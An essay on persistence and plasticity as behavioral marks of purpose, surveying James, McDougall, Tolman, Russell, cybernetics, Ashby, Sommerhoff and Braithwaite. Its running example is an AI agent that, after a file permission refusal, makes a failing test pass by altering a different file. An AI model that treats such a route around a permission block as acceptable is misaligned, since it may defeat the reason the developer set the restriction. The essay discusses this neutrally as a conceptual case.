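# Persistence and plasticity as criteria of purposive behavior, and their application to AI agents

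## The idea that purpose shows in a fixed end reached by varied means

Purposive behavior aims at some end, as when a guinea pig runs across a lawn to reach its burrow. A long tradition in psychology, biology and philosophy holds that an observer can recognize such behavior without looking inside the system, by putting an obstacle in its way and watching what it does. If the system reaches the same end by some other means, that counts as evidence of purpose, but staying wherever the obstacle leaves it does not. Psychologists and biologists developed the idea by studying animals between about 1890 and 1945. Engineers and philosophers then made it more exact, and it is now relevant to computer programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

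### A failing test

Suppose a developer has a program that adds up invoices, and one of its software tests fails. (A software test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks whether the result is right.) The developer asks an AI agent to make the test pass. The agent writes a repair to one file, but the system that stores the project's code rejects it because the agent doesn't have permission to change that file. The agent then writes a different repair in another part of the program and runs the test again. The test passes and the agent stops.

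Most onlookers would say that the agent was trying to make the test pass. The psychologist Albert Weiss was sceptical of such descriptions, in a passage Clark Hull quoted in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). Weiss pointed out that nearly every raindrop eventually reaches the ocean, perhaps by way of several leaves and then the ground. Calling this the drop's purpose would add nothing to the fact that nearly all drops arrive. If "trying" is to be more than a manner of speaking, something must be true of the agent that is not true of the raindrop.

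The claim that an agent is pursuing an end is plausibly a claim about what it would have done if things had gone differently. Suppose an agent's first repair to a program fails a test and its second passes. If the agent was trying to get the test to pass, it would have stopped after the first repair if that had worked, and tried a third if the second had failed. If a colleague had meanwhile repaired the program, the agent would have found the test passing and left the code alone. One success doesn't establish any of this, because a lucky repair looks the same as an aimed one. An onlooker can check the claim only by varying the case, since it concerns a pattern across many cases.

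A system's *goal state* is the condition that it reaches or maintains and toward which observers say its behavior tends. In the example, the goal state is the test passing. A *perturbation* is a change in the system or its surroundings, such as the refusal, that would keep the system from the goal state if it did not respond. *Persistence* means adjusting behavior, within limits, so that the system still reaches or keeps the goal state despite perturbations. An agent that submitted the same refused repair fifty times would be persistent in the everyday sense but not in this narrower one, because it would have adjusted nothing. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the same goal state by different paths or from different starting points. It often accompanies persistence, but not always. A walker who leans into the wind to stay on a path persists without showing that she could have taken another.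 Behavior is *goal-directed* if it meets a stated criterion of tending toward a goal state. The term does not imply conscious intention.

The agent is a *language-model agent*, a language model (a program that generates text) running in a loop in which it takes actions through tools and receives their results. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns. Without a harness, the refusal would never reach the model. The second repair is a *workaround*, another route to completing a task after the expected route has failed or been blocked. The term implies no blame. The developer may welcome the second repair, or may have locked the first file for a reason that also applies to that repair.

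Everyday talk of purpose mixes goal-directedness with conscious intention and with the purpose for which something was made. The cells in a wound stop multiplying once it has closed, though nobody thinks skin has conscious intentions, and a person can intend to write a letter without ever starting it. People make and use knives to cut, but a knife in a drawer does nothing to bring about any cutting. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a study of the comparison between organisms and machines, cites the philosopher Hans Jonas's complaint that later theorists confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. Similarly, the company that built a model may have meant it as a general assistant, while the model's behavior in a particular run tends toward making a test pass. Neither fact settles whether the model is conscious of anything.

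### The criterion before cybernetics

William James gave the contrast its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it forever instead of moving the short distance around its edge to the metal. Air bubbles rising through water likewise stay trapped under an inverted jar. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds another way to her, and a live frog under the jar explores until it swims down and out beneath the rim. Romeo's end is fixed and he can change his path without limit, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet or not by accident.

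James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark of mind. This excluded sticks and stones, which move only when something pushes them. It also excluded digestion, secretion and plant growth, which might look purposive because they bring useful results, but blind machinery might produce those results too. To learn more, an experimenter has to alter the machinery and see whether the result survives. In James's stock example, acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes argued that a mere trigger could not explain this, because a trigger for the right leg would keep moving the stump uselessly (which sometimes happens) and could not set off the left leg.

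James used the criterion to define the scope of his subject, but declined to say whether these writers had drawn the right conclusion about the frog. His reluctance is understandable, because if a headless animal passes the test, either a spinal cord has a mind or the test detects something that can exist without a mind.

In *Psychology* (1912), William McDougall, a British psychologist then at Oxford, proposed to define psychology as the science of the behavior of living things, because he thought "mind" too vague a word to define a science with. He explained "behavior" with examples. A billiard ball that is pushed rolls until its momentum runs out or a cushion deflects it. A guinea pig put on the grass runs back to its hole. If a hand pushes it another way, it turns round as soon as the hand lets go, and if something is placed in front of it, it tries to get past. It keeps trying until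 it reaches home or has no energy left.

The ball also keeps going, so continuing is not enough to show purpose. The ball never makes a fresh attempt of a different kind. McDougall described simple animals as showing persistent striving, with varied means, under unchanged external conditions, when the first movements fail. The conditions must be unchanged because a new movement after a change in the surroundings might be only a reaction to that change. A starfish on its back tries its arms in one way after another until it rights itself, even though its surroundings stay the same. But this distinction is hard to maintain, because the failure of the first movement presumably changes what the starfish senses, just as the refusal changes what the agent receives.

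McDougall meant to exclude mechanical movement, from billiard balls to planets, but in 1912 he left open whether science might one day explain purposive action mechanically too. In a 1930 essay, now a chapter of his *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he held that no mechanistic account of such striving was possible. There he listed the essential facts about what he called hormic activity, meaning activity that springs from an inborn urge toward a goal. Two of these can be observed: the activity tends to continue until the creature attains the goal, and then it ends. He also included an awareness of the goal, however vague, and pleasure in getting nearer to it. He distinguished this "intrinsic" teleology, the creature's own striving, from the "extrinsic" kind, in which a Creator designs things for His purposes. But the guinea pig's behavior is the same whether or not McDougall's stronger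 theory is true, so it cannot support all of that theory.

Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits the American psychologist Edward Tolman with being the first to recognize that the study of animal behavior needs concepts of purpose and knowledge that are open to experiment. Tolman's mark of purpose was "persistence until", meaning that the animal keeps trying until it reaches a particular thing or gets away from it. He added docility, or teachableness, which a rat shows if it blunders about a maze at first but comes to take the shorter way to the food. According to a 1932 review of Tolman's main book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, experiments could show both attributes in an animal as simple as the single-celled *Paramecium*. The docility requirement excludes rigid reflexes, which happen the same way whatever their results. Tolman also meant to exclude any appeal to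 how purposes feel from within.

Tolman disagreed with other behaviorists about the size of the unit of behavior. John B. Watson's school broke behavior down into reflexes, which Tolman mocked as "muscle twitchism". Edwin Holt, one of Tolman's teachers at Harvard, had already shown what this approach leaves out with a thought experiment that Nahas recounts. A swimming creature has a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other. With one spot and one fin, it can only turn in a circle. If it has a second spot and fin arranged the other way round, each reflex corrects the other's excess, and the creature swims toward the light. Nobody can describe what it is now doing without mentioning the light, although each reflex on its own is no more goal-directed than before. Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, later generalized this kind of correction as negative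 feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal state produces a response that reduces the gap.

Tolman at first said that purpose could be seen in behavior itself, and he criticized McDougall for inferring it. His own student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of making the same inference. By 1928 Tolman had conceded the point, while insisting that the inference was still objective. The concession seems right, because an observer sees only movements on any one occasion. It takes many runs to conclude that a rat would have tried another alley if the one it took had been shut, but the conclusion is no less sound for being inferred.

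The fullest list came from E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, in his 1945 book *The Directiveness of Organic Activities*. The journal *In Context* has reissued the relevant chapter, abridged, as Russell's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). He gave five characteristics, which he took to hold normally though not invariably:

1. Action ceases when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If it does not reach the goal, action usually persists.
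3. The action may vary: other methods may replace one that fails, or do more to make up for one that falls short.
4. The organism may reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so that the end-state is more constant than the method.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

Russell applied the list to growth and physiology as readily as to behavior. After a severe loss of blood, a mammal's bone marrow makes new red cells until their number is back to normal. After a transfusion that leaves too many, the body destroys the surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly returns the same amount of blood, neither process starts. The response therefore depends on how far the blood is from its normal state, not on the bleeding or transfusion itself. Similarly, a beetle on its back stops struggling if someone gives it an object to cling to, even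 though the beetle did not bring about the result.

His example of varied action was *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives fixed in a tube. When the zoologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of irritating particles at it, it bent aside. If that brought no relief, it reversed the beating of its hairs to drive the particles off, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away to build a new tube elsewhere. The reversal sometimes came before the bending. A dung beetle that has lost its hind legs rolls its ball with the middle pair and the stumps, and it keeps trying when the middle legs are gone as well. But a beetle that has lost only its forelegs is helpless, so an animal's body limits its persistence.

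Russell saw that parts of his list fit lifeless things. A stone rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom, so coming to an end proves little about purpose, and he granted that a physical system may even reach the same stable equilibrium from different starting points. He excluded the stone because it does not actively persist, use alternative means or succeed in the face of difficulties. He saw an element of effort, usually unconscious and blind, behind these differences. His exclusion therefore depends heavily on the word "actively". An observer can record the use of alternative means but not effort, so a definition that relied on effort would need some way of telling it from mere motion.

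### Why look to behavior

These writers differed, but they all had a practical reason to want a mark of purpose that anyone could observe. As McDougall explained most plainly, each person knows only his own consciousness directly and has to infer everyone else's, and the inference becomes more speculative the less the other creature resembles him. It is fairly safe with a neighbor, doubtful with a guinea pig and close to guesswork with a starfish. A test of purpose that required settling the question of consciousness first would be unusable for most animals.

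It would stall on machines too. A developer may have every number that makes up a language model and still be unable to tell from them what the agent is aiming at. Asking the agent does not solve the problem, because its answer is more behavior, which may not fit the rest. But the developer can run the invoice task again with a different file locked, or with the test already passing, and see what the agent does.

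## Purpose as the correction of error: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as the behavior of systems that reduce the difference between the present state of affairs and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed the idea with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified the behavior of animals and machines under a single scheme. McDougall had used purposive striving to distinguish a guinea pig from a billiard ball, and the new scheme counted a torpedo as purposive, like the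 guinea pig.

### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study an object by its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that modify it). They set aside how the object works inside. They defined behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and admitted that the term is too broad to be useful unless it is subdivided.

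Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first divided behavior by its source of energy. In active behavior the object itself supplies the energy of the reaction, although it may have stored that energy earlier. In passive behavior the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. A bird's soaring is also passive, because the bird only controls energy that remains in the air around it.

Active behavior is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues used several cases to reject the view, held by some, that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel precisely so that it will favor no result. A clock is made for a purpose and runs in an orderly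 way, but its movement does not tend toward any particular final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but it can also fire at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it performs. By contrast, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

The difference between the clock and the torpedo is clearest when something disturbs them. If someone moves the hands of an ordinary clock ten minutes forward, it stays ten minutes fast. If a current pushes the torpedo aside, or the ship turns, the torpedo changes course and may still hit. The designers' intentions are irrelevant to this test, since both machines were designed with some intention. McDougall drew a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic teleology, but he would not have counted any machine as intrinsically teleological.

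Rosenblueth and colleagues further divided purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way, as they do in the torpedo. When a snake strikes at a frog, the movement is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. They therefore classed the strike as purposeful behavior without feedback, along with the behavior of a machine that is set to hit a lamp but is insensitive to light. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behavior with feedback.

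The last division is between behavior that predicts and behavior that does not. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it gets information about distance from the scent but none about time. The order of a prediction depends on how many paths the animal must foresee. The cat's prediction is first-order, because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that the nervous system of a rat or dog was probably incapable of third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what sets humans apart, though they offered no experiment in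 support.

### How correction works and how it fails

Engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In positive feedback, which some amplifiers use, part of the output returns as input with the same sign, adding to the signal without correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which an object's current distance from the goal controls what the object does next.

They gave no equations, so the following numerical example is not from their paper. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 8 degrees away from its target, and at each step it corrects a fraction *k* of the remaining error. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − *k*), so after *n* steps the error is 8 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ degrees. A negative error means the torpedo is now pointing to the other side of the target.

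| Fraction corrected, *k* | Multiplier, 1 − *k* | Error after each of three steps, starting from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −4, 2, −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −8, 8, −8 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −12, 18, −27 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 12, 18, 27 |

The error shrinks whenever *k* lies between 0 and 2. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and a wave knocks the torpedo another 6 degrees off course just as the error has fallen to 1 degree. The error becomes 7 degrees, then 3.5, then 1.75. This is a very simple form of persistence, in which the mechanism responds to the error whatever its cause and so needs no information about waves.

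With *k* at 2.5, the torpedo always turns the right way, but too far. An error of 8 degrees produces a turn of 20 degrees, which leaves it 12 degrees off on the other side. The next turn is 30 degrees, and the swings keep growing until the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light. If the machine overshoots badly, the light acts on it more strongly from the other side and swings it back even further, and the oscillations grow until it misses. They explained that feedback without enough damping becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

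They compared this machine to a patient with disease of the cerebellum. At rest the patient shows no obvious disorder. When asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he swings his hand more and more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The resemblance between the two oscillations is weak evidence for this, because quite different faults can make a system oscillate. But whatever the cerebellum does, the patient's movement is directed at his mouth even though the glass never gets there, so a definition of purposeful behavior cannot require success.

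The feedback account also answered an old objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their ends. Scientists had rejected teleology mainly because it seemed to make a later event, such as the torpedo's hit, cause an earlier one, such as its turn. In the feedback account, the torpedo's present error causes the turn. The process can be deterministic, and Rosenblueth and colleagues saw no conflict between determinism and teleology in their sense. In the failing-test example, the refusal might likewise serve as an error signal, though the feedback loop runs through the harness as well as the model.

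### Two tensions in the definition

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behavior at some time. Yet they also classed some purposeful behavior as having no feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog. They may have meant that the snake sees the frog before it strikes and lacks signals only during the strike. But seeing the frog beforehand is not negative feedback as they had just defined it, because it gives the snake no information about the error in its strike. If the frog jumps, the snake misses. A snake that misses can strike again, so one could look for feedback over a longer period, but they did not argue this.

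Neither suggestion helps with the machine insensitive to light. It never receives a signal from the lamp, so someone must have aimed it. It is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not count as purposeful.

The other difficulty is the phrase "may be interpreted", since a determined observer can interpret almost anything as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was vague and even "operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept too useful to give up. They began their defense with voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects that purpose, and the movements follow automatically, without her choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. They called this a physiological fact, and used it to explain why experimenters who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had learned so little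 about voluntary movement. The stimulation activated an output pathway without activating a purpose.

Even if this is right about people, it does not give us the same kind of fact about torpedoes. For a torpedo, the obvious candidate is the feedback loop. The definition therefore becomes precise only for the narrower class, where "teleological" means "controlled by negative feedback".

### Taylor's objections

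Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definition seven years later. The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science carried his comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder.

Some of Taylor's objections in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) concerned wording. He noted that a perfectly still object would count as behaving if other things moved around it. This is true but matters little, because a still object supplies no energy for a reaction and so is excluded at the first division. He also noted that the 1943 paper left "correlation" undefined, and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. This objection is more serious, because everything stands in some relationship to everything else, so nearly any final condition could be a goal. The definition of a goal is also hard to apply to a search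 for something that does not exist.

In *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles (1999) writes that Taylor's larger aim was to show that the cyberneticists had either stretched "purpose" until it could apply to any behavior or relied, without acknowledging it, on inferences made by a human observer. He gave the example of a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. It reaches a final condition at a definite moment, but nobody would say that it had been aiming at midnight. Another example was a submarine that follows a boat because a cable ties them together.

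Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They called purely verbal analysis "trivial and barren" and appealed repeatedly to the needs of science. They also imagined a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on feedback control, opens by quoting the passage about the car. The question is a good one for anyone who thinks that only living things can have purposes. It does not answer Taylor, because the example takes the purpose for granted and he wanted to know how an observer could establish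 it.

They answered that neither the clock nor the submarine is a true servomechanism with negative feedback. Hayles points out that they could explain this only by discussing how the mechanisms work inside, although they had promised in the 1943 paper to classify objects by their behavior alone. She adds that Taylor missed the chance to make this point in his rejoinder.

Hayles has found a real inconsistency, but it was perhaps avoidable. An observer can exclude the clock without opening it, by moving its hands forward an hour or running several clocks of the same make. If stopping at midnight was an accident, it will not recur under these changes. The submarine is harder to exclude, because the cable will keep pulling it toward the boat however the boat turns. But if the boat supplies the energy, the submarine's behavior is passive, and the 1943 scheme had already excluded it. To check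 this, the observer has to trace the energy through the cable, which goes a little beyond watching where the submarine ends up.

In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted the criticism that he had not offered his own conception of purpose, and supplied one based on desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold even if he had never thought about it. Taylor continued to argue that an observer cannot reliably tell purpose from chance from external behavior alone.

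The reply therefore dealt with Taylor's two examples, though it somewhat compromised the 1943 method, but it did not answer his question about how to identify the goal. A torpedo that hits a ship has also reached a certain depth and burned a certain amount of fuel, and each of these is a final condition. Someone with the wiring diagram can reasonably identify the goal as the condition from which the mechanism measures its error. Without the diagram, an observer would have to vary the ship's position, the depth and the fuel separately and see which result still occurs. Taylor's own proposal does not make the observer's task easier, since desires and beliefs are at least as hard to observe as feedback loops.

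### Ashby and the variation of means

The torpedo described by Rosenblueth and colleagues shows some persistence and plasticity, though they did not name these as a pair of criteria. It corrects for disturbances and can reach the ship from many starting points, but always by the same operation, turning toward the target. A thermostat is even more limited. It switches the heating on when the room is cold, and if the furnace breaks down, it leaves the switch on and cannot warm the room another way, such as by closing a window. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a similar limit in a toilet tank, where a float opens a valve when the water is low. If the valve stops opening, a person has to refill the tank by hand. In James's example, by contrast, Romeo could climb the wall or find some other way to Juliet.

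W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to know how a machine could change a way of responding that fails. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) called a machine that can do this an *ultrastable system*. It has main variables, which an observer watches, and internal settings that determine how those variables affect one another. The settings stay constant while the main variables remain within certain limits. If a variable crosses a limit, a setting jumps to a new value and goes on jumping until the variables settle inside the limits, then stays at the value that worked.

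Ashby built the homeostat out of four units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each magnet's distance from its central position controlled an electric current that moved the magnets in the other units. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either came to rest at the center or swung away faster and faster. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers, and four stepping switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations of them. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the center, its switch began to move.

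In one experiment Ashby used a single unit and reversed a connection, so that the current drove the magnet away from the center. The magnet moved to its limit, the switch advanced one position, and the new setting happened to work. Ashby then reversed the connection again. Three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back, and when he pushed it aside afterwards, it returned.

He also tied two magnets together with a light glass fiber so that they had to move as one, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine. This made the system unstable, and it stepped through its settings until it reached a stable combination. When he removed the fiber, the system became unstable again, so the new settings had depended on the constraint.

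Ashby contrasted the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aircraft level. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons (the flaps that control roll) the wrong way round, the pilot keeps increasing every roll "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but would then change its settings until it found some that leveled the aircraft.

The invented torpedo can show the same thing. Wrong wiring makes *k* equal to −0.5, and the error grows from 8 degrees to 12, 18 and 27. Suppose that any error above 25 degrees, on either side, makes the machine pick a new *k* at random. If it picks 2.5, the error becomes −40.5, so it picks again. If it now picks 0.5, the error shrinks to about −20 and then −10, and the machine keeps this value because the error stays within 25 degrees. One feedback loop corrects the error, and a second corrects the way the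 first does so. In lecture slides on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) links these loops to two kinds of disturbance that Ashby thought many organisms face: frequent small pushes to the main variables, and occasional sudden changes in the conditions that govern them.

Ashby thought that animals work like this too. He quoted the observations of *Stentor* that Russell also used. If the irritating particles are still there when the animal comes out of its tube, it contracts again at once, without going back to the milder responses it tried first. Jennings concluded that an animal in harmful conditions keeps changing its behavior until some change brings relief, but he gave no physical reason why the changes should stop there. Ultrastability supplied one, though Ashby noted that this assumes *Stentor* contains internal settings of the right kind.

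The homeostat varies its response without any way of judging which setting is likely to work. A person who tried keys at random would seem purposeful mainly because she stopped when the door opened. It is also unclear how many means the homeostat has. Every setting works through the same currents and magnets, so an observer could describe a change of setting as a different means or as an adjustment to the same one. This ambiguity doesn't arise for *Stentor*, because bending aside and swimming off to build a new tube are plainly different actions.

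## Three definitions: Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that their 1943 definition of purposeful behavior was vague. Over the next three decades, philosophers and biologists tried to replace it with conditions that a system either meets or does not. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recalls that philosophers then gave goal-directedness as much attention as biological function, though few discuss it now. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel wrote three of the most exact definitions. Like the cyberneticians, they wanted a single account of people, other organisms and machines, but none of them made negative feedback a condition.

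### Sommerhoff: a response that matches its circumstances

A successful response has to suit the circumstances in which it occurs, as a hunter's aim has to suit the position of the deer. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff, a German-born scientist working in England, tried to define what makes such a fit more than luck. He called it *directive correlation*. The definition concerns events at three times. First there is some variable, C. Later, at a single moment, there is a response R and a circumstance E. Last comes the goal condition G. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, with respect to G, if C could have taken a range of other values and three things are true across that range:

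1. A change in C would have changed both R and E.
2. Every pair of R and E that results from the same value of C would lead to G.
3. A mismatched pair, with R from one value of C and E from another, would not lead to G.

Sommerhoff called C the *coenetic variable*, from the Greek word for "common", because it is a common cause of the response and the circumstance.

A gunner firing at an aircraft is a simple example, with invented numbers. The aircraft flies in a straight line at a steady speed and passes over a church. The gunner judges its speed at that moment and fires two seconds later. The shell takes another three seconds to reach the aircraft's line of flight, so the gunner has to aim at the point the aircraft will reach five seconds after passing the church. If the aircraft flies at 100 meters per second, that point is 500 meters beyond the church. The coenetic variable is the aircraft's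 speed over the church. The response is the aim of the gun at the moment of firing, the circumstance is the aircraft's position and speed at that moment, and the goal condition is a hit.

| Gun aimed beyond the church at | Aircraft flying at 100 m/s | Aircraft flying at 120 m/s | Aircraft flying at 140 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | hit | shell 100 m behind | shell 200 m behind |
| 600 m | shell 100 m ahead | hit | shell 100 m behind |
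| 700 m | shell 200 m ahead | shell 100 m ahead | hit |

A gunner who judges speeds correctly will produce only the three hits on the diagonal. The other six combinations are the mismatched pairs.

Suppose the aircraft flies at 120 meters per second and the shell hits it. A gun rusted in place, pointing 600 meters beyond the church, would also have hit it. The difference is that the gunner would have aimed elsewhere if the aircraft had flown at 100 or 140 meters per second, while the rusted gun would not. Directive correlation therefore depends on counterfactual cases, meaning cases that did not occur but could have.

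The condition about mismatched pairs ensures that the result depends on the matching. If the gunner's shells destroyed everything within 300 meters of where they burst, all nine combinations in the table would bring the aircraft down. The gunner might still swing the gun to follow the aircraft, but this would not affect the result.

Read strictly, though, this condition is too demanding. Suppose Romeo would climb the wall to reach Juliet, but would find another way round if the wall were higher. The other way would also get him to Juliet when the wall is low, so this "mismatched" response would succeed and the condition would not be met. It would be odd if having a spare method made him less goal-directed. A looser condition would avoid this result by requiring only that a response suited to one case would fail in some of the others.

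Like the feedback account, the definition explains how behavior can fit a future event without that event causing it. The aim of the gun and the position of the aircraft agree because both depend on the aircraft's earlier speed. No signal has to return from the target after the gunner fires, so the definition covers the snake's strike at a frog, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had trouble fitting into their scheme. The frog's position just before the strike affects both the direction of the strike and the frog's position during it. If the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the jump changes the circumstance without changing the response, so such jumps lie outside the range in which the correlation holds.

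Their other awkward case was a machine that cannot detect light but that someone has set to hit a lamp. Moving the lamp would not change what the machine does, so the machine alone fails Sommerhoff's test. But if the person would have aimed it differently had the lamp been elsewhere, the person and the machine together pass.

The degree of directive correlation depends on how wide a range of the coenetic variable it covers. A gunner who can deal with any speed between 60 and 250 meters per second shows more of it than one who can deal only with speeds between 100 and 140. These ranges can be compared because they lie on the same scale, but the definition does not rank a gunner who copes with more speeds against one who copes with stronger winds. Sommerhoff also applied the idea to learning and evolution, where the interval between the coenetic variable and the response is longer than in single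 actions. For example, the color of tree bark in a region may influence both the color of a moth many generations later and the color of the bark on which that moth rests.

*Final models* (2023), a paper on how goals can account for statistical correlation, describes a similar pattern in the weather and the heating of a house. Each affects the indoor temperature, but neither causes the other. If an occupant wants the house warm but not hot, the heating will be on if and only if the weather is bad, so the two become dependent. An occupant whose only aim is never to be hot must keep the heating off in good weather but can have it on or off in bad weather. One whose only aim is never to be cold must turn it on in bad weather but can have it on or off in good weather. If the occupant cares only about the electricity bill, the heating will vary with the bill alone. Each goal therefore implies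 a different pattern, and a single sunny day with the heating on would refute the hypothesis that the occupant wants the house warm but not hot.

In Sommerhoff's terms, the morning's weather could be the coenetic variable, since it influences both the heating's setting and the afternoon's weather. But suppose nobody is at home, and the heating has a faulty switch that damp air happens to close. If damp mornings lead to cold afternoons, the faulty heater satisfies all three conditions. Sommerhoff could accept this, because he was defining a pattern of events, not its origin. Anyone who thinks the faulty heater has no goal will want a further condition about how the system came to behave as it does.

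### Braithwaite: the range of circumstances in which the goal would follow

Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, gave a simpler definition in *Teleological Explanation*, a 1947 address to the Aristotelian Society, and developed it in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He drew on Russell's observation that organisms reach the same end by various means, and tried to state it without referring to effort.

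For a system in a particular state, some sets of conditions it might meet would start a chain of events that ends in a given goal, and others would not. Braithwaite called the class of all the sets that would lead to the goal the *variancy*. Behavior is plastic with respect to the goal if this class has more than one member, and the larger the class, the more plastic the behavior. The chains of events may have little in common except that they end in the goal.

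Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, builds on Braithwaite's concept and illustrates it with a rat in a maze that has food at the center. To count the class of circumstances in which a rat reaches the food, suppose that the maze has four entrances and that only two passages lead to the food, a left one and a right one, each either open or shut. Four entrances and four arrangements of the passages give 16 possible circumstances. In four of them both passages are shut and no rat could reach the food. A capable rat reaches it in the other 12, so its class has 12 members. A second rat finds its way only from the north entrance and always takes the left passage. Its class has two members, because from the north it succeeds whenever the left passage is open, whether the right one is open or shut.

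An observer who knows the class of circumstances in which a rat would reach the food can predict the end without predicting the means. This is perhaps the clearest practical reason to describe behavior by its goal. Let φ be that class and ψ the class of circumstances that might occur tomorrow. If every member of ψ belongs to φ, the observer can expect the rat to reach the food. Suppose an assistant will put the rat in at one of the four entrances and shut one of the two passages, but has not yet chosen the entrance or the passage. ψ then has eight members. All eight belong to the capable rat's class, so the observer can predict that it will eat tomorrow without knowing what path it will take. Only one of the eight belongs to the other rat's class.

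An observer can never see the whole class at once, and Braithwaite described two ways of knowing about it. One is to generalize from past cases. If the capable rat has reached the food every time in nine of its 12 circumstances, the observer may infer that it would succeed in the remaining three. The inference is much stronger if the nine cases include all four entrances than if they are mostly from the north. The other is to deduce the class from the mechanism. An observer who learns that the rat follows the smell of the food can work out that it would succeed wherever it can detect the smell and an open passage leads to the food. She can also work out that a fan blowing the smell away would make it fail, even if nobody has tested this.

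Braithwaite thought that explaining behavior by its goal was most valuable when the knowledge came from past cases rather than from the mechanism. Someone who understands the mechanism can deduce each of the rat's movements and has little need to mention their goal. But past cases are a poor guide to circumstances unlike any that have occurred, and knowledge of the mechanism can show when the rat would fail. In practice observers often use both, since with a rough idea of how the rat finds food they can judge which circumstances are worth testing.

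Kodaj recounts an objection from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, that the size of the class depends on how finely we describe the circumstances. The second rat succeeds in only two circumstances, but we could divide each into a thousand by moving a molecule at the entrance to a thousand slightly different places. The rat would then succeed in 2,000 circumstances and might seem very plastic. Kodaj replies that this is just a trick of description, and that we should describe the goal and the activity leading up to it at the same level of detail.

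Another reply is to compare the share of circumstances in which each rat succeeds. If we divide all the circumstances in the same way, the capable rat's 12 become 12,000 and the total becomes 16,000, but the capable rat still succeeds in three cases out of four and the second rat in one out of eight. These shares depend, however, on which circumstances we include in the total. If an observer added 100 mazes with no open passage to the original 16 circumstances, both shares would be small. Braithwaite's definition therefore gives a definite answer only relative to a list of circumstances, and the choice of list needs its own justification.

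Braithwaite's definition also omits Sommerhoff's requirement that the response should vary and that mismatched responses should fail. If the gun that has rusted in place fired a shell that destroys everything within a kilometer, it would bring down an aircraft flying at any speed in the table. Judged by the size of the class alone, this gun is plastic. Sommerhoff's requirement excludes it because the gun does the same thing in every case.

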